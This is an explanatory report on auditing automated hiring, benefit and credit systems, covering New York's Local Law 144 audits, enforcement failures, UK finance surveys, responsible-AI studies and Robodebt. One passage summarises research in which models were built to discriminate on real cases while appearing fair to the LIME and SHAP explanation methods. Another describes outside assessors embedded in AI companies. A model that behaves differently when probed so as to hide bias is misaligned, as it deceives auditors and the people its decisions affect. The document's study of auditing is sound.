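### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the audits themselves. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. The city keeps no central list, and some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

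The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report that the researchers cite. The gap between these figures does not show how many companies are breaking the law, because many of these programs may only store applications and some employers may have no relevant jobs in New York City. The search may also have missed some audits.

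Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although a tool still in use needs a new audit every year. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. For 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

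Of the audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier sample, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because those reports contained about 30 ratios each and could easily include one low figure. All of the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. The audits also differed in how they calculated the ratios. The rule compares each group with the most selected group, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did.

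Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records, and the type of data was unclear in the remaining 9%. In at least one audit, the "scores" were computer-generated random numbers. If a large group of men and a large group of women get random scores, about half of each group will score above the median and the impact ratio will be close to 1. Such an audit would make any tool look fair, however biased it was with real applicants.

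Historical data can also mislead, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide a problem at a small employer, as the table shows.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

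The small employer could post the 0.95 ratio on its website, as long as it had given its own records to the auditor. A candidate reading the audit could not find the 0.40. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' records.

Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results in different reports without explanation. All of them were in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooled data, which the law allows, could explain the duplicates, but readers cannot tell whether it does.

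The rule for scoring tools can miss disparities in who gets interviewed, because it compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and employers rarely interview everyone above it. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median. An audit that followed the rule would report a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, who are 15 men and five women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

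### How missing data can reverse a result

Applicants do not have to state their sex or race, and many don't. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and report only how many there were. In the 2025 study, 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the impact ratio for women is

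0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

and the tool passes the four-fifths rule. Now add 40 applicants of unknown sex, five of whom the tool selected. If all 40 are women, the tool selected 47 of 140 women, or 33.6%, and the ratio becomes

0.336 / 0.50 ≈ 0.67

which fails. If all 40 are men, the tool selected 55 of 140 men, or 39.3%. Women are now the more selected group, and it is men who have a ratio below 1, at about 0.94. The published figure of 0.84 would be the same in both cases.

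If the five selected applicants were men and the 35 rejected ones were women, the ratio would be 0.59, which is even worse for women than the first case. None of these patterns is especially likely, but people may well withhold their sex or race because they expect discrimination, so it would be unwise to assume that applicants with missing data resemble the others.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for the published ratios. Let s be the number of people selected from a group, n the number who applied, and x the number of applicants with unknown characteristics. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its selection rate would lie between

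s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. In the example, with s = 42, n = 100 and x = 40, the range is 0.60 to 1.17.

The lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. That limit assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as known applicants, the share fell to 28%. These percentages measure how many of the reported ratios are inconclusive about discrimination, not how many tools discriminated.

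The same method also works on the city's own example of a good audit. In the rule's example, a CV tool has an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, with 250 people of unknown sex or race left out. If race was the missing item for all 250, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.27.

Auditors could easily remedy part of this by publishing the selection rate for unknown applicants, though the law does not require it. The employer already knows which of these applicants the tool selected. In the example, publishing the rate would reveal that the tool chose only 12.5% of people who did not state their sex, a far lower rate than for those who did.

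### How well the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page says people can report an employer for not having the audit done, not posting the summary, or not giving notice. Candidates have to know that a tool was involved before they can make any of these complaints, and an employer that gives no notice removes the easiest way to find out.

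Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received many complaints. Mayuga also said the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". They made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The low number of complaints was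 therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department might have disputed some of these, but if all 17 were real and included the one it found, its review caught at most about 6% of the violations. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

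Both reviews started from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. They could therefore find flaws in those audits but could not identify employers that should have published one and hadn't, which may well include the worst offenders.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked for those employers. Wright and colleagues describe a law that relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. By Timko and Schmidt's account, the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement is allowed but rarely used. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints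 were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

### Changes in 2026

New York's department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that he had made algorithmic decisions one of the department's early priorities. The city has increased the department's budget and staff and created a Research and Analytics Division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The added money and staff could remedy the shortage of expertise that Mayuga described, but they do not change who decides whether the law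 covers a tool.

The duties look much the same. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes, in August 2026, the same annual audit, public summary and notice that New York City adopted in 2023. It also describes different approaches in two states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it. As of June, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires disclosure instead of audits.

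New York requires employers to measure disparities but does not limit them. Illinois limits discriminatory effects without requiring measurement, so an employer there that never calculates its selection rates could break the law without knowing it, and rejected applicants' lawyers could miss the violation too. Connecticut offers a mild incentive to measure, because courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

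### Governance tools that need testing themselves

The tools that auditors and agencies use can also be faulty. In *Risky Analysis* (2023), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools from governments and international organisations. The tools included guidance, checklists, scoring systems and software meant to help people assess AI. More than 38% mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that Kaye and Dixon consider faulty for this purpose.

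One of these is the four-fifths rule, which some tools implement in a few lines of code and use to measure fairness in other countries and other kinds of decision. In the benefits office, software that labeled the score's impact ratio of 0.95 "fair" would be worse than no software, because an official might then never look for the gap in wrongful flags.

The other two methods, LIME and SHAP, try to explain a model's individual decisions. LIME makes small changes to a case, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for a case and its average prediction, then divides that difference among the features using a method from game theory for sharing a team's gains among its members. Both can produce a chart showing that, say, rent mattered more than income.

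Charts that show which features drove a model's decision can be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate to produce their explanations. The explanations then pointed to harmless features. An auditor should therefore not accept such an explanation as proof that a model ignores race. The result does not show that ordinary explanations are usually wrong, because a vendor would have to build a model like this deliberately.

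The World Privacy Forum's percentage also needs careful interpretation, because it includes tools that merely mention a method. The reviewers relied largely on existing research about the methods and did not measure how often each tool led someone to a wrong conclusion. Their more basic complaint, that governments publish such tools without any regular procedure for checking that they work, is harder to answer. A simple check would be to give a tool data from several systems, some with known biases and some without, and count how many it identifies correctly. Auditing firms could be tested the same way. If five firms received identical records and only two noticed a planted disparity, employers and regulators would learn that some firms miss problems others find, which no published audit can show.

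### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders much deeper access than New York's auditors usually get. Their arrangements cover general-purpose models rather than hiring tools or benefit scores, but they show which terms an audit contract has to settle. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026, and OpenAI published its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026.

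| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessors | Six staff members of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Veto over reports | None | Assessors publish independently |
| Control over publication | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

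Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR and Anthropic's other evaluators work under agreements with the companies they assess. The other evaluators also get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's agreements bring in more organisations, which makes it less likely that all of them overlook the same problem. An agreed scope can make up for a lack of time or expertise, but it can also leave a difficult subject outside every organisation's assignment. The power to redact may be harmless, depending on how the companies use it, but readers of a report can't see what was removed. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating how many passages the company removed and whether the removals affected their conclusions.

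In New York, by contrast, the employer publishes the auditor's results, usually as a page of ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that these reports typically did not say what access the auditor had. Employers often lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can inspect the model or its training data. The embedded assessors have more access and more freedom to report what they find, but as in New York, publishing a criticism does not oblige the company to change anything. The White House accord, which sets a 31 December deadline for appointing outside auditors, may lead other developers to make similar arrangements.

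### The case for imperfect audits

Defenders of Local Law 144 can point out that almost everything known about its failures comes from records that exist because of it. Before 2023, job applicants could almost never find a commercial hiring tool's selection rates by race and sex. The audits are patchy, but researchers have turned them into a public data set, and state officials used researchers' lists to check the city's work. People could notice the random scores only because the audits were published.

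The law has also created paid work for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, and Wright and colleagues credit the law with starting a market for auditors' services and giving them a place to try out methods. Auditing expertise takes years to develop, and a city that waited for perfect standards would still have none. Early mistakes also show lawmakers what to specify. It is now obvious that a law should require audits to include the selection rate of applicants with missing data, but few people would have thought of it in 2021.

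The strongest argument against weak audits is that people believe them. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers never found a published audit in which it failed a tool. Applicants who read such claims may be less likely to complain than those who read nothing.

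Other places have not simply built on New York's example. Connecticut studied a law with compulsory audits but chose notices instead. That choice may reflect lobbying or cost more than any judgment about whether audits work, but it counts against the hope that a weak audit law naturally leads to a stronger one. We also have no good evidence yet that New York's audits have made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the New York law has reduced discrimination, increased it, or made it harder to monitor.

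Some fixes would be fairly easy. The 2025 study makes ten recommendations, including a public repository for all audits, a standard format, figures that reflect the thresholds employers actually use, and wider access for auditors. It also proposes that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcement agency before they start using a covered tool.

Registration would work better if it included employers that believe they are exempt. They could file a one-page statement naming the tool and explaining why the law does not cover it. Each year, inspectors could pick 50 of these statements at random, ask for the real weights, and watch recruiters use the software. An employer that used any such tool without an audit or a statement would be in breach. This would add paperwork for many small firms with harmless software, and the city would need more inspectors than it had in 2023.

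## Surveys and interviews: what organisations know about their own systems

New York's inspectors could ask an employer how much weight it gives a CV score, but the answer would be of little use if the employer didn't know. Few private firms publish error rates, so surveys and interviews are often the best available evidence of what they know about their systems.

### What British financial firms know about the AI they buy

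The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's fourth AI survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers and other firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Of the respondents, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

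UK financial firms increasingly buy their most important AI systems from third parties. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of high-materiality systems, up from 35% in 2024. Each firm decides for itself which systems count as high-materiality.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
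| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | 16% | 7% |
| High-materiality share of third-party systems | 17% | 10% |
| High-materiality share of in-house systems | 16% | 5% |

In 2024 a third-party system was about as likely as an in-house one to be high-materiality, and by 2026 it was almost twice as likely. The high-materiality share of both groups fell even though the number of high-materiality systems rose, so firms must have reported many more minor tools. Much of the growth is probably in generative AI, which made up 56% of systems in 2026. Foundation models, a similar category, made up 17% of uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

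Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for in-house ones. 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurance, which means the vendor's own statements and test results. Since 24% and 81% total 105%, at least 5% of firms had deep knowledge of third-party systems and also relied on the vendor, if the same firms answered both questions.

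The 53% is a share of systems and the 24% is a share of firms, so the figures do not show that firms poorly understand three quarters of their important third-party systems. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten systems or fewer. A small lender with three tools therefore counts as much towards the 24% as a bank with several hundred. The regulators also warn that the respondents and the scope of the survey have changed since 2024, which makes the trends less certain than the 2026 figures.

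Understanding a system thoroughly is also different from having evidence that it works. The hospitals that validated Epic's sepsis model measured its errors without having built it. A lender could do the same with a third-party credit score once its loans had been repaid or defaulted. But an engineer may understand every line of an in-house model and never have compared its error rates for different groups.

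The figures on monitoring are therefore more worrying. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. So at least 44%, or about 46 firms, had a policy but did not report ongoing monitoring. This supports the claim that principles alone do little, though a firm whose only AI tool summarises meetings may not need much monitoring. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems and no other area for more than 11%, so most of the systems surveyed are probably not used for decisions about individual customers.

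The trade body techUK argues that financial firms do not need to own their technology as long as they have control and choice. Buying can be sensible. If 200 lenders use the same credit score, it would be wasteful for each of them to inspect the code, and the vendor's specialists may do it better. But a vendor's test can't replace each lender's own comparison of scores with repayments, because lenders have different customers and only the lender finds out which of its customers repay.

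Wraight reports that 54% of respondents struggled to apply model risk management, the process banks use to check their models, to models from vendors. For 34%, limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI. British regulators have gained powers over the resilience of four large technology companies on which the financial system depends. A regulator could use these powers to find out whether a cloud service would survive an outage, but not whether a credit score running on it wrongly rejects people, which remains the lender's job to check.

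### Six years of studies inside AI companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build AI systems, published from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns.

The researchers started with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They grouped the findings into themes. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. The review excludes studies that covered only public-sector developers, so its findings apply more to the vendor of the benefits office's score than to the office.

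Deng and colleagues find progress in how organisations handle fairness. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not consider fairness relevant to their work. Some discovered biases by accident or discussed them informally, and in one study, staff were told to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than look for harmful bias. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, established procedures for fairness testing, and staff whose performance reviews take documentation into account. Many developers who had never heard of fairness toolkits, software that calculates measures such as the impact ratio, now use them and adapt them to their work.

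Most of the evidence for this trend compares different people in different years, so the later participants may simply have worked at more careful companies. In one of the more convincing studies, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. This is evidence that attitudes changed, though not necessarily that the systems they built did.

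Law seems to affect what developers pay attention to. Europeans often traced their awareness to the EU's data protection law, and privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared concerns. But a legal duty does not guarantee competent testing. In finance, hiring and healthcare, some organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff who knew how to do it.

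### What still goes wrong

More than 120 of the studies report that people responsible for this work lack the necessary knowledge or training. Developers in several studies did not understand the differences between common fairness measures. A 2023 study found that many developers applied every measure in a toolkit and then picked some to justify the model. A developer who did this at the benefits office could report the reassuring impact ratio and leave out the gap in wrongful flags. Some widely used tools are also faulty, so using tools more does not always improve testing.

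More than 120 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Another common complaint is that tools and guidelines do not fit the product, the industry or the way a team works. Developers struggle to keep documentation current when models change quickly, and some fear that filling it in has become a formality. Generative AI has made the work harder because it can produce so many different outputs that teams struggle to define a fair one.

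These counts show that the problems are common in the research, but they don't measure what share of companies have them. Researchers often ask participants about obstacles, and a large company with many approachable employees may appear in several studies.

Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. Interviews can show whether developers find a checklist useful or ignore it because it takes too long. They are poor evidence that the checklist makes systems fairer, since companies that adopt one may also have more staff, stricter customers or a recent scandal. To isolate its effect, researchers could give 40 teams the same flawed hiring model, randomly choose 20 to use the checklist, and count how many in each group find the flaw. The ethics-code experiment described earlier used a control group, but it tested answers to hypothetical problems.

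The review excluded tool evaluations that did not study people, so it misses some relevant experiments. Even so, most of the recommendations in this literature, including more training, mentoring and dedicated roles, are reasonable but unproven. A company that adopts them should measure whether its systems improve.

### Five explanations for the gap

In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), Daniel Schiff and colleagues offered five explanations for why companies with good principles fail to act on them. The table compares these with the later findings.

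| Explanation | Example in the benefits office | What Deng and colleagues report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The effects of AI are complex | Nobody expects an insurance payout to look like fraud | Generative AI has made effects harder to assess |
| Many people share accountability | The vendor, manager and caseworker each blame another | It is often unclear who is responsible for documentation |
| Technical and non-technical experts think differently | A lawyer asks for "fairness" and an engineer asks which measure | Both groups still struggle to explain their work to each other |
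| There are many tools, and it is hard to choose | The vendor picks a measure because the software offers it | More people use the tools, but misuse is common |
| Organisations separate related jobs | Staff who handle complaints never meet those who retrain the model | Specialised roles and oversight boards are more common, but support is uneven |

The explanation about tools is now the most outdated. In 2020 a company could more plausibly say that its developers had never encountered a fairness toolkit. Developers may now have one but lack the time or training to use it properly. Dedicated staff should reduce the problems caused by dividing work among separate jobs, but only if they can delay a release or get the data they need.

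Schiff and colleagues proposed impact assessments that are flexible, repeated and open to the people affected. Such an assessment could bring the office's lawyers, engineers and claimants together. It might not help if the organisation already suspected a problem and preferred not to confirm it.

### How a suspected problem goes untested

Suppose an engineer at the company that sold the benefits office its fraud score suspects that the score is harder on claimants born abroad. The engineer has the model but would need the results of the office's investigations to check, and the office has nobody who can analyse those results. The contract requires an accurate score but does not mention error rates by group, so the company would charge extra to test them.

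Neither the vendor nor the office is eager to pay for a test. A good result would change nothing. After a bad one, the vendor could lose its next contract, claimants' lawyers could request the results, and the office manager would have to explain why the office had used the score for two years. It is easier for the manager to accept the vendor's assurance and for the vendor to say that its customer decides how to use the score. The suspicion could last for years even if nobody lies or breaks the contract.

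For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One participant, who worked on business software that rates the risk of forced labour in supply chains, said that most companies do not care about the problem until investors apply pressure, and that revenue has to come first. A technology developer argued that ethical questions belong to whoever applies a technology, because its creator cannot know how people will use it. An investigator who works with dark web data left the final judgment to the courts.

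Another participant, who builds tools for police and border agencies, warned that agencies buy systems without understanding how vendors developed them. Charities can have similar incentives. A participant who advises them said that a non-profit project's real customer is the donor rather than the person it is supposed to help.

A contract could remove some of these obstacles. It could require a test on the office's own cases, with results for each group, before the final payment. It could also name the person who must act on the results and oblige the vendor to cooperate with an independent tester. A large government department could probably insist on such terms, but a small lender that buys a standard product might have to join with other customers to get them.

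### The argument against a single gap

Some scholars think the phrase "principles-to-practice gap" misdescribes the problem because it implies that an organisation starts with a clear principle and then implements it well or badly. Ruster and Davis (2025), whom Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite, are among those who describe principles and practices as recursive, meaning that each keeps changing the other. People work out what a principle requires when they encounter a particular data set, user or failure.

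At the benefits office, staff might begin with the principle that honest claimants should keep their payments. After the case of the insurance payout, they might decide that this principle includes giving claimants a chance to explain unusual income before any suspension. On this view, the case has led staff to revise their understanding of the principle as well as correct the procedure.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel add that developers make many ethical choices in work that appears technical. They decide which data can represent trafficking, what counts as ground truth, and what a system may infer about a person. A participant from an international organisation noted that a rise in recorded victims may only mean that more victims received help. Developers who treat those records as the full extent of trafficking have already left unrecorded victims out of the model, and an ethics review of the finished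 model may come too late.

Nearly all the participants wanted to reduce exploitation but reached very different conclusions about privacy, so commercial incentives cannot fully explain their disagreements. Even two participants who could both sign a statement supporting privacy and victims' rights disagreed about how to use data. One participant's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims. The chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses, and includes a button for leaving quickly in case an abuser is watching. The other participant, the dark-web investigator, wanted to combine as much data as possible and argued that privacy must give way where people are being exploited.

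The study follows a concern through four stages, and it can disappear at any of them: whether people notice it, how much weight they give it, whether they can act on it, and whether it ends up in the system. A team building an app for workers considered adding photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided photographs were too dangerous for the workers and left them out. In another project, a forced-labour tool that remained unfinished, a developer wanted to spend time with the people it would affect but had no money, contacts or authority to do so.

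An auditor who only asks whether a system has a working privacy control could pass both the chatbot and the investigator's database, since each may protect its data as its owner intended. The auditor also needs a record of what the owner took "privacy" to mean, which alternatives the team rejected, and whether anyone consulted the people at risk. More training would not settle a disagreement between experts who already understand each other.

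However, the argument does not make testing less necessary. Once the benefits office has decided that honest claimants should face similar risks of a wrongful flag, rates of 8.2% and 3.1% do not meet that requirement, whatever anyone now thinks fairness means. The office may later revise the requirement for good reasons or because it failed the test. Dating its requirements and publishing the reasons for them would help outsiders tell which. Some of the study's own cases also look like ordinary gaps, such as the developer who knew what responsible work required but lacked the resources for it. It is also still fair to speak of a gap when a firm has promised to monitor its systems and doesn't.

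The study's evidence is also limited. Fourteen interviews can show that people with a shared cause disagree, but not how often. The researchers found six participants through professional contacts and five through referrals, and interviewed no survivors. They also read a lot into some answers. When one participant had little to say about racial profiling, the researchers suggested this may show how an investigative outlook limits the concerns a person notices. The participant may equally have been embarrassed, or cautious about discussing police work.

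### What people say and whom researchers ask

People can report only what they remember and are willing to disclose. A firm answering its regulator's survey has a reason to appear careful, so an admission of ignorance is more believable than a claim of knowledge. If the 24% figure for deep knowledge of third-party systems is wrong, it is probably too high, and the 77% for in-house systems could be inflated too. In a 2020 study that Deng and colleagues describe, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

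A regulator could check such answers cheaply by picking 30 firms at random and asking each for the latest error rates of its most important third-party system, overall and by group, with the data behind them. A firm that needed three months to answer would not have known the rates when it completed the survey. Repeating the exercise every two years would show whether firms' knowledge of these systems was keeping up with their use of them.

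The studies also come mostly from a few rich countries. Deng and colleagues say in one passage that 130 of the 161 studies included Americans, and in another that about 38% did. On either figure, the United States is the most common source of participants. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that meet its criteria, so they know the field well but are partly reviewing their own work.

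Geography may influence what researchers count as awareness. One study in the review found that American developers worried about AI worsening racial and gender inequality, while Chinese developers hoped it would narrow regional income differences. The review treats the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI. They could also reflect a different idea of fairness, which a questionnaire written around American concerns might not mention.

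## Official inquiries: how automated decisions went wrong and who noticed

A royal commission can make officials hand over their emails and answer questions under oath, so it can uncover embarrassing facts that a firm could leave out of a survey. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which investigated an Australian system for recovering welfare overpayments, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Parliamentary, court and state records also contain enough detail to reconstruct the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the failure of MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. In each case, an ordinary official could have understood the rule that did the most damage.

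### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, by barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the Commission's overview of how the system used those records:

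1. Software compared the employer's total with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the total, the software spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Wherever the average was higher than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the excess benefit as a debt. The department often added a 10% penalty.

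In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 a recipient earns each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Maria earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no income.

| Per fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
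| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income (A$26,000 / 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The reduction is 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight, so after 13 fortnights Maria appears to owe A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 she received.

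Her neighbour Tom earns the same wages in the same fortnights, but he secretly claims the benefit while he is working and stops when he loses his job. He owes the full A$6,500. The software would calculate a debt of A$5,850 for him too, because he and Maria have the same annual income and each claimed for 13 fortnights. No calculation can tell their cases apart without data on when they earned the money. If the employer had reported exact dates of employment, Maria's false debt would have disappeared, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

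People with irregular work were most exposed to this error. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Commission, also identifies students as exposed, because their academic year does not match the tax year.

The rule was simple arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand, so complexity cannot explain why oversight failed, and testing the rule required no new methods. Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, sometimes obtaining detailed payment records from employers. The department could have taken 300 of those files and used a spreadsheet to compare the debt calculated by averaging with the actual debt. Because these cases were the most likely to involve an overpayment, the test would probably have made averaging look more accurate than it was, but it should still have found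 people like Maria.

### Who noticed, and what the government did

Plenty of people noticed the problem. The Commission's overview describes a long series of warnings:

| Date | Who raised the problem | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Recipients, welfare groups and journalists | Ministers defended the system |
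| From March 2017 | Members of the appeal tribunal | The department corrected individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors | The department cancelled one claimant's debt and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

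The department had also seen the problem in its pilot. Only about 40% of recipients made contact, so averaging would decide most of the remaining cases. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's conclusion that, at full scale, 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department went ahead without properly evaluating the pilot. After a trial release to about 1,000 people, it began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016.

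Robodebt's staff had little chance to correct the results. In January 2017 a whistleblower said that officers were instructed not to check the software's results against evidence already on file from a recipient or employer. Reviewers in several of the earlier experiments did better when they had information that the system lacked.

The appeal tribunal did find the common fault. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, tribunal member Terry Carney first ruled income averaging unlawful in March 2017, and did so four more times that year. But decisions at this level were private, so the department could recalculate the debts in those cases, avoid an appeal that might have settled the law, and keep averaging other people's income.

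The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme in early 2017. When he asked about the 2014 legal advice, officials told him that the department had since changed the process to let recipients correct their income, though this had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman relied on the department's account and concluded in an April report that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. From then on, ministers cited the report against critics, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

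### Debts, remedies and responsibility

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. A debt based only on averaging was legally invalid even if payslips would have shown a real overpayment, so some of the 433,000 may still have owed money. Nobody has established how many did.

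The government promised refunds in 2020, and in 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million for people who had paid. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024. According to SBS, the first settlement did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. The court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is A$3,800 each. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

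Assigning blame took almost as long. In 2021 the judge, Bernard Murphy, thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which had far more documents, found that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

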